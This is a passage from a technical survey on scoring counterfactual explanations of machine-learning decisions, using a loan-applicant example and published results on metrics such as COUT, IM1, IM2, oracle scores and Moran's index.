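In the lender's formula, the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the boundary. Counterfactual A raises z by 1.6 over a scaled L1 distance of 0.40, or 4.0 per unit of distance, so the slope of p with respect to distance at the boundary is 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.00 for A. The corresponding slopes for B and C are 1.28 and 1.11.

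B has the steepest path because it relies most on the credit score, which adds the most to z per unit of its range. In a linear model like this one, slopes differ between explanations only because the paths point in different directions, and the result changes with the units. If the income range is 100 instead of 50, the slopes become 2.00 for A, 1.50 for B and 1.55 for C, and A moves from last to first.

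Sharpness can also be measured by the width of the zone in which the probability rises from 25% to 75%. A narrower zone means a sharper boundary. Along A's path, the zone runs from an income of about $45,000 to about $72,500, a width of 0.55 in scaled units. The widths for B and C are 0.43 and 0.50. An applicant would probably find the width easier to understand than a slope, since it is the range of incomes for which the decision is fairly close. But A's income of $60,000 lies inside the zone, so finding the far edge requires extending the path to incomes not included in the explanation.

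Neither version works for a decision tree, a model that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. Applicants who reach the same endpoint get the same probability, so the output changes in steps. Suppose a tree gives a probability of 30% to applicants with incomes below $55,000 and 70% to the rest. The slope is zero on both sides of the step and infinite at the step. The 25–75% zone doesn't exist, because the tree never gives a probability as low as 25% or as high as 75%.

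The solution is to measure the change across a finite window centred on the crossing. With a $10,000 window (0.2 of the original range), the tree's probability changes by 0.40, a sharpness of 2.0 per unit. With a $20,000 window, the change is still 0.40, so the sharpness drops to 1.0. The lender's smooth formula gives 0.99 and 0.95 for the same two windows. Because doubling the window halves the tree's sharpness but barely changes the smooth model's, anyone comparing them should use the same window for both and report its width.

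### Adding the changes one at a time

The COUT score, which Khorram and Fuxin introduced for images in 2022, measures how quickly the decision switches as the changes accumulate. One starts with the original image, copies in the pixels that differ most from the counterfactual, records the model's probabilities for the fact and the foil, and repeats this until the whole image has changed. Each set of probabilities forms a curve. In the notation of *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), where AUPC is the area under such a curve,

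COUT = AUPC(foil) − AUPC(fact)

The score runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the first few changes are enough to make the foil likely.

The same calculation works for the loan. For C, the larger scaled change is to income. Making it first raises the approval probability from 0.18 to 0.52, and lowering the debt then raises it to 0.83. The area under this curve is 0.52, the area under the refusal curve is 0.48, and COUT is 0.03 after rounding. COUT is −0.29 for A and −0.25 for B, with B's changes made in the order credit score, income, debt. A makes only one change, so its curve has no intermediate points and its COUT is the sum of the starting and final approval probabilities minus one.

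COUT accounts for the order and number of changes, which the probability change does not measure. But COUT relies on the model's output for partly altered inputs. An image that is part zebra and part horse resembles nothing in the training data, so the model's probabilities for it may not be meaningful.

*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* compares its method with an earlier one, ACE, on three pairs of animals. In all three, the version whose images stayed most similar to the originals had the lowest COUT. For cheetahs and cougars, that version, one of ACE's, scored 0.91 for similarity and 0.02 on COUT, while the main version of the new method scored 0.62 and 0.51. This suggests a trade-off between contrast and similarity to the original, although the version with the least similar images had the highest COUT in only one pair.

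Failed attempts to change the model's decision probably explain part of the gap. For zebras and sorrel horses, the most similar version of ACE succeeded in only 47% of cases, compared with 88% for the new method, and an image that never reaches the foil is likely to have a low COUT. COUT also varied with the pair of animals, ranging from −0.06 to 0.52 across the three pairs for the new method. Plausibility scores depend on the target class too.

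### Predicting nearby decisions from the explanation

A person who has read an explanation may use it to guess how the model would treat similar cases. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, and later Guidotti, measure an explanation's discriminative power by crudely imitating this guesswork. A nearest-neighbour rule predicts that each nearby case will get the same decision as the original input or the counterfactual, whichever is closer. The score is the share of these cases for which the rule agrees with the model.

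Counterfactual A raises the applicant's income from 40 to 60, so the rule predicts approval for everyone who earns more than 50, whatever their debt or credit score. The model doesn't approve this applicant until her income reaches 58.75. The rule is therefore wrong about her between 50 and 58.75, which is 44% of the path from the original to A. The rules from B and C are wrong for 38% and 2% of their paths. C's rule is the most accurate because C lies about as far beyond the boundary as the applicant lies short of it, which puts the midpoint almost exactly on the boundary.

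The result can depend on which test cases are used. Sokol and colleagues test the rule on the real cases closest to the original input, with equal numbers from each class. The nearest approved applicants probably lie just across the boundary. The rule classifies them correctly if the counterfactual is also just across the boundary, but may assign them to the original's class if the counterfactual is much further away. Sokol and colleagues point out that close counterfactuals are therefore likely to score well, even though a counterfactual near the boundary is by definition not discriminative. They call this a deficiency of the formula, but use the formula because it is common.

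The rule is also a poor model of a human reader. Someone who learns that an income of 60 would have been enough might reasonably conclude that 55 would not have been. Only experiments with people can show whether readers place the boundary at the midpoint, at the counterfactual itself or somewhere else.

### Different explanations for different cases

Two further scores compare explanations with one another. Input contrastivity, the term in DFKI's catalogue, is the share of cases, or pairs of cases, that receive different explanations. If a lender told every refused applicant to earn $60,000, the score would be zero. Output contrastivity compares explanations of different outcomes for the same case. The regions of a photograph that support the label "car" should differ from those that support "dog". According to DFKI, researchers measure the overlap with distances, rank correlations or image-similarity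 scores.

Researchers developed both mainly for feature attributions, which give each feature a score for its importance, and neither transfers well to counterfactuals. Input contrastivity is too easy to achieve if one compares the exact numbers in counterfactuals, since two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar may get counterfactuals that also differ by a dollar. Even random advice would get a nearly perfect score. One would at least need to treat nearly identical advice as the same and check separately that the counterfactuals are valid.

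Output contrastivity has a different problem because valid counterfactuals for two different foils always differ, since a model makes only one decision about any given input. Checking whether they differ is therefore uninformative, although measuring how much they differ might be useful. If the model can only approve or refuse, a refused applicant has only one foil, so there is no second explanation to compare.

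### Doubling the weights

If the lender doubles every weight in its formula, z doubles for every applicant and keeps its sign. Every decision therefore stays the same, and A, B and C remain valid at the same distances. But the probabilities move away from 0.5. The original applicant's probability of approval falls from 0.18 to 0.05, and C's rises from 0.83 to 0.96.

| | A | B | C | A, doubled | B, doubled | C, doubled |
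|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised contrast | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Contrast per unit of L1 | 0.86 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 1.26 | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Slope at the boundary | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.21 |
| Width of the 25–75% zone | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COUT | −0.29 | −0.25 | 0.03 | −0.40 | −0.42 | 0.05 |
| Share of the path past the boundary | 6% | 12% | 52% | 6% | 12% | 52% |

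When the model's weights double, A's contrast rises to 0.50, all the slopes double and all the widths halve, although applicants would notice no difference in the decisions. These scores therefore partly measure how the model scales its confidence. An auditor who found higher contrast at one lender than at another could not conclude that the first lender's explanations were better. Within one model, most of the scores still rank A, B and C in the same order after the doubling, but A overtakes B on COUT.

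A model trained on past loan approvals is calibrated if its probabilities match the approval rates, so that loan officers approved about 83% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.83. The original and doubled versions can't both be calibrated, so their probabilities are not equally good. Calibrating each model before scoring its explanations removes differences caused only by overly extreme or overly moderate probabilities. But two calibrated models can still differ in confidence, for instance because one lender has more informative data about its applicants. That lender's explanations would then show more contrast, for a reason unrelated to how they were chosen or worded.

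The measure in the last row of the table avoids the problem by using only the decisions. It divides the length of the path beyond the boundary by the length of the whole path, so it stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the decisions unchanged. It also works for a decision tree. But it measures only the relative size of the overshoot, so it can't distinguish an overshoot that makes the outcome much more certain from one that leaves its certainty unchanged.

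### Closeness against contrast

For a model whose output changes smoothly, the closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is 0.5. In the loan example, a counterfactual on the boundary has a contrast of 0.5 − 0.18 = 0.32, the lowest possible for any valid counterfactual for this applicant. Searching for the smallest change therefore always produces an explanation with the least possible contrast. Closeness and contrast conflict less in a decision tree, because the probability jumps at the boundary. In the tree above, the closest counterfactual already has a probability of 0.70.

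One compromise is to look for the closest counterfactual that reaches a higher probability, such as 0.8. The L1-closest counterfactual on the boundary raised the credit score by 75 points, to 715. Reaching 0.8 takes an increase of 144 points, or only 110 with doubled weights. Requiring "80% confidence" can thus lead to different advice for the same applicant from two models that make identical decisions.

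Sokol and colleagues argue that a single probability is too crude for this purpose, because a model can be unsure for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where the outcomes really overlap, as when applicants with almost identical files have received different decisions. Epistemic uncertainty arises where the model has seen too few cases to know where the boundary should be. They estimate the two by training several models on the same data and comparing their probabilities:

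total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric uncertainty = average entropy of the individual predictions

epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the outcomes. For two outcomes, it is 1 bit when each has probability 0.5 and falls to 0 at complete certainty. If two models both give an applicant 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.71 bits of it is epistemic. More data could settle the second case but not the first. On this account, a contrastive counterfactual should have low aleatoric uncertainty and so lie away from the region where approved and refused applicants mix. A plausible one should have low epistemic uncertainty.

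They tested the idea on nine datasets with ensembles of 20 neural networks and compared their method with four others. A version that used only uncertainty had the best overall results for validity and discriminative power but did poorly on proximity and sparsity. Adding distance to the objective made the counterfactuals closer but somewhat reduced their validity and discriminative power, a trade-off one would expect from the geometry.

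Another of their results casts doubt on the metric. Counterfactuals that they optimised only for low epistemic uncertainty scored slightly better on discriminative power than those that they also optimised for low aleatoric uncertainty, even though their theory links discriminativeness to aleatoric uncertainty. Either the theory is wrong about this or the nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure discriminativeness well. The second seems more likely, since they had already criticised the score on other grounds.

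Going further past the boundary may make a counterfactual more robust to small changes in the input. In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) compared the closest counterfactuals with plausible ones, which must also lie where cases with the desired outcome are reasonably common. They made small random changes to the original input and measured how far the counterfactual moved. They found evidence that plausible counterfactuals are more robust, and so recommend using them. They are concerned that explanations that aren't robust can be unfair. Of two applicants with similar finances, one might learn that she needs a slightly higher income, and the other that he needs a much higher income and several other changes.

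The purpose of the explanation determines which side of the trade-off matters more. An applicant who wants to know how close she came to approval needs to know the boundary, which is at an income of $58,750, and a counterfactual with a probability of 0.83 would mislead her about it. An applicant about to spend a year paying off debt would probably prefer a margin of safety, because the lender may retrain its model before he applies again.

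### Equally accurate models with different boundaries

The decision boundary is part of the model, so its position can affect the scores whatever method generates the explanations. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measured how much this position varies between models of similar accuracy. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of several pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then searched for a change to each test case's embedding that would switch the prediction to the runner-up class, within a fixed distance and number of steps.

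For each task, they compared the two encoders that were closest in accuracy:

| Task | Encoders | Gap in accuracy | Gap in share of predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet50, ViT | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

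On the digits, the share of predictions that the search changed was 65 percentage points higher for one model than for the other, although their accuracies differed by about one point. Retraining only the classifier, from different random starting points, also altered this share. For film reviews with the BERT encoder, it varied by 33 points between retrained versions, while accuracy stayed the same to the nearest point. The largest such variation was 59 points, with an accuracy range of 2 points, and the smallest was 6 points.

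Gemou and colleagues explain these differences with two quantities. The first is the approximate distance from a case to the boundary:

boundary distance = |gap between the top two classes' scores| / steepness of that gap

The scores here are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. For the refused applicant, the gap is 1.5 and its steepness in scaled units is √(4² + 5² + 6²) = 8.8, so the distance is 1.5 / 8.8 = 0.17, the same as the L2 distance to her closest counterfactual. Doubling the weights doubles both the gap and the steepness, which leaves their ratio unchanged, so this measure doesn't depend on confidence scaling. The second quantity, local data support, is measured as the distance from the case to its 20th-nearest example of the target class. A shorter distance means more support.

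Boundary distance predicted which searches would succeed on new cases, and adding data support improved the predictions. Accuracy explained much less. Data support matters because a search can cross the boundary and end at a point that resembles no real case. In one illustration, a search that started from an image of an 8 failed to reach the class "3" and stopped 11.32 units from the nearest examples of a 3. A search that also moved toward examples of a 3 succeeded and stopped 6.06 units away.

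The success rates may depend more on scaling than the boundary distance does. In the standard search, each step's size is proportional to the classifier's weights, so the search moves farther in the same number of steps when the weights are larger. The encoders may also spread their embeddings over different distances, so a fixed search radius could be relatively large for one encoder and small for another. Gemou and colleagues changed the optimiser, step size, radius and number of steps, and found that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, though less so for step size and radius. The gaps between models are probably real, but their exact sizes depend on the search. The experiments cover only linear classifiers on fixed encoders, and a change to an embedding need not correspond to any realistic image or text.

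Overfitting also makes boundary distances differ. A model that fits its training data too closely tends to have a winding boundary that passes near many of the training cases. Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off*, measure this closeness as the probability that a random change of limited size alters the decision. In the loan example, about 16% of random changes with an L2 length of 0.25 would lead to approval. If the boundary were half as far away, about 33% would. Veglianti and colleagues show that this probability tends to rise as a model overfits, and suggest using it as a warning sign of overfitting.

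A lender could therefore improve its proximity scores by overfitting its model, and the closer counterfactuals would describe a boundary that partly reflects noise in the training data. A comparison of two methods for generating explanations should use the same model for both. When comparing two lenders, one should report boundary distance and accuracy on new cases alongside any score for the explanations.

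Neither Gemou and colleagues nor Sokol and colleagues tested their measures on people, so their results don't show whether a reader learns more from a counterfactual on the boundary or from one well past it. The section on comprehension studies describes a related learning experiment that compared closest with plausible counterfactuals.

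## Interpretability scores based on resemblance to real data

None of the scores so far measures whether a counterfactual describes a case that could exist. For example, raising the refused applicant's credit score to an impossible 1,000 gives a valid, high-contrast counterfactual that changes one feature. Researchers use plausibility scores to catch such cases. Some also call them interpretability scores, on the assumption that people understand a counterfactual better when it looks like a real member of the foil class (the cases that actually have the other outcome).

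### Resembling the foil class

Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, turned this assumption into two scores that researchers still use. They count a counterfactual as interpretable if it lies close to the training data, and especially to the training cases in the foil class. Their example is a house that a model values below £500,000. Changing only the number of bedrooms in the house's description raises the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly normal among houses in general, but its floor area is typical of a cheaper house, so it looks odd among houses worth more than £500,000. They therefore consider this counterfactual not very interpretable.

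The same explanation is ideal by the standards of sparsity. Van Looveren and Klaise acknowledge this conflict and found it in their experiments. One of their datasets describes cell nuclei in breast tissue with three numbers for each attribute, such as the mean radius and the worst radius. A search for sparse counterfactuals tended to change single numbers from many attributes. Their own method changed more numbers, but more of them belonged to the same attribute, which makes sense because a larger worst radius usually comes with a larger mean radius.

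They did not ask anyone whether the realistic versions were easier to understand.

### How IM1 and IM2 work

Both scores use autoencoders, which are neural networks trained to copy their input through a bottleneck. The first half of the network compresses an image into a small set of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between the image and its copy. The small set of numbers can't encode every possible image accurately, so the network learns the regularities of its training images. It then copies similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the copying error, called the reconstruction error, indicates how unfamiliar an image is.

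Van Looveren and Klaise train a separate autoencoder on each class. For handwritten digits, one learns only from 3s, another only from 5s, and so on. They also train one on all the digits together. Write AE_foil(x′), AE_fact(x′) and AE_all(x′) for the copies of a counterfactual x′ that the three kinds produce. Then

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_foil(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_fact(x′)‖² + ε)

IM2 = ‖AE_foil(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

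The double bars with a square stand for the sum of squared differences over all pixels, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. IM1 compares two copying errors. A value below 1 means that the autoencoder for the foil class copies the counterfactual better than the one for the original class does. IM2 compares two copies, which should be similar if the foil class describes the image as well as the whole dataset does. Van Looveren and Klaise divide by the sum of the absolute pixel values in IM2, intending to make classes comparable. Lower scores are better for both measures.

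Two altered images of a 5 illustrate the scores. The model labels the first a 3, but to a person it still looks like a 5. The autoencoder for 5s reconstructs it better than the one for 3s, so IM1 is 1.81. The general autoencoder turns it back into a clear 5, so IM2 is also fairly high, at 0.15. The second image is recognisably a 6, with an IM1 of 1.04 and an IM2 of 0.12. Even this good example has an IM1 slightly above 1, so 1 isn't a suitable pass mark. The two images also have different foils, which matters when comparing their scores.

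The main experiment generated up to 1,500 counterfactual digits with each of six versions of a search. In the version that looked only for a small change, adding a pull toward a prototype (the average of nearby foil-class cases in compressed form) reduced the average IM1 from 1.56 to 1.16 and IM2 from 0.165 to 0.109. The comparison is partly circular, because the search optimizes for what the scores measure.

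Van Looveren and Klaise also used a statistical test to compare the counterfactuals with real digits. When they tested each class separately, the versions without a prototype mostly did worse. The small-change search did well when they pooled the classes, because its images barely differed from the real digits it started from. The same weakness later showed up in other plausibility scores, including IM1.

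### IM1 for the loan applicant

A very crude autoencoder shows how the ratio behaves. Suppose its bottleneck is so narrow that it returns the average of its class whatever the input. For approved applicants, take an income of 65, a debt of 15 and a credit score of 690, the typical approved applicant from the section on sparsity. For refused applicants, suppose the averages are 40, 30 and 620. With each feature divided by its original range, the errors are:

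| | Error, approved average | Error, refused average | IM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.32 | 0.01 | 22.0 |
| Counterfactual A | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Counterfactual B | 0.17 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| Counterfactual C | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Original with a credit score of 1,000 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 0.84 |

B is the closest of the three counterfactuals by range-scaled distance and has the worst IM1, because an applicant with an income of 45 still looks more like the people the lender refuses. C is the furthest away and has the best IM1.

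The last row shows a flaw in the formula. The impossible applicant resembles neither group, yet it scores better than B because it is slightly closer to the approved applicants than to the refused ones. Both errors are enormous, but the ratio doesn't reflect their size. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) cites a recommendation by Mahajan and colleagues to report the numerator and denominator of each score separately, which would have revealed the large errors in this case.

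### Two checks that disagree

In 2021, two teams tested IM1 and IM2 and came to opposite conclusions about which one works. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) trained autoencoders on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, then scored real digits from the target class, which are as plausible as a counterfactual can be, and random images from another dataset, EMNIST. A useful score should easily separate the two groups. IM1 did, but IM2 values did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the researchers dropped IM2 from their evaluation.

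Labaien, de Carlos and Zugasti (2021), in *DA-DGCEx*, found the reverse. They compared a new generator with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method on 10,000 digits. Average IM1 was almost the same for both (1.21 for the new generator and 1.20 for the prototype method), but the new generator scored better on IM2. They also showed two cases where the prototype method's image looked less realistic but had a much lower IM1. In both cases, IM2 gave the more realistic image the better score.

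The findings are compatible, since distinguishing digits from items in another dataset is a different task from ranking two altered digits. The evidence against IM1 here is also limited to two examples that the researchers chose and judged by eye. They had trained their generator using an autoencoder's copying error, which may have given it an advantage on IM2. A larger comparison later that year cast doubt on both scores.

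### Three generators, three datasets

Hvilshøj and colleagues compared three ways of generating counterfactual images. The first, a search method from Wachter and colleagues, makes tiny changes that look unrealistic. The second is the prototype method. The third, which Hvilshøj and colleagues had developed earlier, uses a generative model (a network that can produce new images) to make larger but more realistic changes.

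The first test used FakeMNIST, an artificial dataset in which the position of a coloured dot in the top-left corner determines the label and the digit is irrelevant. A good counterfactual moves the dot and leaves the digit alone. The generative model did this almost perfectly, and every score ranked it first, with an IM1 of 0.68 against 1.03 for the prototype method and 1.22 for the small-change search. But moving the dot was also the smallest change any of the three methods made, so this dataset can't show whether a score rewards realism or just small changes.

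Ordinary digits and CelebA-HQ, a set of photographs of faces, separate the two. For the faces, the task was to change whether a classifier detected makeup. Lower is better in every row except the last:

| | Digits: small change | Digits: prototype | Digits: generative | Faces: small change | Faces: prototype | Faces: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 plus L2 distance | 16 | 43 | 99 | 147 | 344 | 684 |
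| IM1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Fréchet distance | 50 | 308 | 91 | 206 | 484 | 98 |
| Oracle score | 73% | 38% | 93% | 83% | 33% | 90% |

On digits, the generative model scores best on IM1 and IM2, as Hvilshøj and colleagues thought it should. On faces, the three methods score nearly the same, and the most realistic images score worst on both metrics.

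Only the researchers judged which results were "most realistic." The generative model also produced explanations for its own classifier, while the other two methods produced them for an ordinary network, so the table is better evidence about the scores than about the methods.

### Why nearly invisible changes score well

An adversarial example is an input changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to alter the model's decision. It is almost worthless as an explanation, because a person sees the same picture with a different label.

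Suppose a search turns a 7 into a "9" in this way. Both autoencoders then receive almost the original 7, so IM1 is almost the same as for an unaltered 7. The score is poor, as it should be, if the autoencoder for 9s copies 7s badly, but it is close to 1 if that autoencoder copies them about as well as the one for 7s does. This probably explains the results on faces. A network that has learned to copy faces with makeup can most likely also copy faces without it, so leaving a face almost untouched gives a score near 1. A generator that really adds makeup may also add blur or detail that neither autoencoder copies well, which can make its score worse.

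Some classes are also easier to copy than others. Hvilshøj and colleagues show an image of a 1 with two counterfactuals, a 7 and a 0, which look about equally realistic, but the IM1 score for the 7 is half that for the 0. They suggest this is because the 0 has more white pixels and so more room for error. Methods that choose different foils can therefore get different average scores even if their images are equally good.

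IM2 has a similar problem with dark images. In one example, an almost completely black image scores better than a recognisable 8, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to copy. The denominator may also contribute, because if pixel values run from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), a black image has the largest possible total of absolute values, which lowers its IM2.

### Scores from different autoencoders

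These scores have no standard set of autoencoders, so each team trains its own. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same digit counterfactuals twice, first with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and then from 0 to 1, retraining the evaluation networks each time. IM2 × 100 for the small-change search rose from 0.55 to 2.46. Most of the increase occurs because IM2 divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. A typical digit is mostly black, so its 784 pixels give a sum of nearly 400 on the first scale but only about 100 on the second.

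IM2 ranked the three methods in the same order on both scales. But if one paper had reported the prototype method on the first scale (0.53) and another had reported the generative model on the second (1.47), a reader comparing the two scores would have picked the wrong method. This could happen in practice because Van Looveren and Klaise used the first scale, Mahajan and colleagues used the second, and their published IM2 values differ by roughly a factor of ten.

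IM1 varies less with the scale but still varies between papers. For the prototype method on digits, Van Looveren and Klaise report 1.21 using all the terms of their search. With similar settings, Labaien and colleagues got 1.20, but Hvilshøj and colleagues got 0.99. That gap is as large as many of the differences reported as improvements. Scores are more dependable within one study. When Hvilshøj and colleagues repeated the digit evaluation with ten sets of retrained networks, the differences between methods remained statistically significant.

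### Asking a second classifier

Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two scores that are harder to improve with invisible changes. Both rest on the assumption that such changes exploit quirks of one model and will usually not change another model's prediction.

The oracle score uses a second classifier, the oracle, trained separately for the same task. If f is the model being explained, o the oracle and C the set of valid counterfactuals, then

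oracle score = (number of x′ in C for which o(x′) = f(x′)) / (number of x′ in C)

The generative model had the highest oracle score on both digits and faces. The small-change search still reached 83% on faces, so some of its changes evidently altered the oracle's classification too.

Hvilshøj and colleagues warn that the score may reflect the oracle more than the model. Their results support the warning. When they changed the pixel scale and retrained the networks, the score for the small-change search fell from 73% to 48% on the same images. Taylor-Melanson, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *Causal Generative Explainers Using Counterfactual Inference*, trained ten oracles and reported the average score with a confidence interval, which at least shows how much the score varies with the oracle.

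The oracle score also penalises realistic counterfactuals that lie near the decision boundary. Suppose a second lender trains its own model, and its z is 0.15 lower for everybody. It would approve counterfactuals B and C but refuse A, whose z is only 0.1 in the original model, even though A is realistic. A low oracle score can therefore mean either that the counterfactuals are adversarial or that the search stopped as soon as the decision changed.

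The Label Variation Score (LVS) suits datasets that have several labels for each image, such as makeup, lipstick and smiling. One trains a separate oracle for each label and measures how much its prediction changes between the original x and the counterfactual x′:

LVS for a label = average over all cases of JS(oracle's prediction for x, oracle's prediction for x′)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. A counterfactual that adds makeup should have a high LVS for makeup and a low one for smiling. On FakeMNIST, the generative model scored high for the dot and zero for the digit, while the other methods also changed the digit. On faces, the generative model had the largest effect on makeup, lipstick and attractiveness, and only a small effect on smiling and high cheekbones.

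The LVS can show what an explanation changed by accident, which no single number can. But it requires many labels, it misses any attribute that nobody has labelled, and someone must decide which labels may change together. For example, lipstick may reasonably change with makeup, but it is less clear whether "attractive" should. The LVS also ignores direction, so an image that increased the makeup oracle's confidence in the original answer would still raise the score for makeup.

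### Distances, outliers and whole collections

Most other plausibility scores measure closeness to real data more directly. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the average distance from the counterfactual to its q nearest training cases:

plausibility = (1/q) Σ ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

This also works for tabular data and would flag a credit score of 1,000. But the neighbours can come from either class, so a counterfactual surrounded by refused applicants scores as well as one surrounded by approved applicants. The formula measures whether similar applicants exist, not whether they get loans. The plausibility score in *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), which is the reconstruction error of a single autoencoder, has the same limitation.

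Outlier scores account for how crowded a region is. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of cases around a point with the density around its neighbours, so the same gap makes a point more of an outlier where cases are tightly packed. *CONFEX* (2025) reduces the result to +1 for a counterfactual that is consistent with the data and −1 for one that isn't.

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, object that LOF ignores class labels, which are usually available. They recommend the trust score, which divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. This score resembles the inverse of IM1, but it uses distances instead of reconstruction errors and so needs no autoencoder.

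They also show why the model's own confidence is a poor substitute for such scores. A network they trained on digits was often about 99% confident that a picture of a shirt was an 8, whereas trust scores were significantly lower for clothes than for digits. A very simple generator did well in their comparison. It retrieves the nearest real digit of the foil class, which is plausible by construction, though usually further from the original. A lender could similarly use a real approved applicant as the counterfactual, if its customers did not object.

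The Fréchet distance from the table above compares whole collections of images. A network first converts every image into a list of numbers. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of these lists for the real images and the counterfactuals, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ their covariance matrices (which record how the numbers vary together), then

Fréchet distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

This score can't be calculated for a single explanation. It also doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original, so a generator could score well by producing realistic faces unrelated to the input. On digits, Hvilshøj and colleagues found that the small-change search scored better than the generative model, although its results were harder to recognise. On faces, the generative model scored best. They suggest reporting this score together with the LVS or the oracle score.

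### Image structure and the choice of foil

In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026) tested whether different plausibility scores agree. They ran five generators on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), using nine classifiers in total. For each of 100 images per classifier, they tried to generate a counterfactual in every other class.

They also introduced a check borrowed from geography. Moran's index measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values:

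I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, x̄ is their average value, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of these weights. Smooth shapes score close to 1 and random speckle close to 0. The index can reach −1 for a checkerboard if only pixels that share an edge count as neighbours. Kareem and colleagues also count diagonal neighbours, which have the same value in a checkerboard, so it would score about 0 with their weights.

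The index needs no training and is easy to understand. In one example, four counterfactuals of a 7 scored between 0.45 and 0.73, and the lowest-scoring one had a visible checkerboard pattern in one corner. But the index doesn't take classes into account, so an untouched 7 that the model now classifies as a 3 would score as well as any real digit. Kareem and colleagues therefore propose using it to filter out broken images, and it can't replace the other scores.

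The prototype method had the best average IM1 on both datasets (1.08 and 1.02) and the worst Moran's index on both (0.50). The correlation between IM1 and a measure of similarity to real foil-class images was 0.01 across 22,877 digit counterfactuals and −0.07 across 12,353 from CIFAR-10. A low IM1 and a high similarity are both supposed to be good, so the correlation would have been strongly negative if the two scores were consistent. Moran's index was somewhat more consistent with similarity, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.17, but Kareem and colleagues think this mostly reflects the unusual images of the prototype method. Because IM1 and similarity are almost uncorrelated, at most one of them can be a good measure of plausibility, unless plausibility is several qualities.

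The choice of foil made a large difference to success. The table shows the percentage of attempts on digits that reached the requested class in time, and the percentage of images for which at least one class worked:

| Generator | All target classes | At least one target class |
|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% |
| Prototype method | 67% | 100% |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% |
| Small-change search | 61% | 77% |
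| PIECE | 27% | 79% |

PIECE looks slightly better than the small-change search when judged by its easiest target for each image, but over all targets it succeeds less than half as often. It turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. Time limits caused some of the failures, and Kareem and colleagues suspect that unsuitable settings and programming errors caused others.

Average plausibility scores, like average distances, leave out failed attempts. PIECE's scores for similarity and Moran's index on digits were among the best, but they covered only the quarter of attempts that it completed. An evaluation should therefore report results for each foil separately.

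### What people draw

All of these scores rest on the assumption that people want counterfactuals to resemble the foil class. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) tests this by having people make counterfactuals. The researchers trained a network on MNIST and picked 50 of the 107 test digits it got wrong. They showed each digit to 42 computer science students, with the network's label and the correct one, and asked them to edit the image to help the program label it correctly. They told half of the students to make the smallest changes possible. In a pilot with doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas, five people edited 30 images.

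The researchers averaged everyone's edits of each image and compared the result with the output of four generators. On digits, the scores were:

| | Small-change search | CEM-PN | Prototype method | Revise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 (lower is better) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| LOF (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Confidence under dropout | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
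| Substitutability | 43% | 43% | 49% | 46% | 50% |

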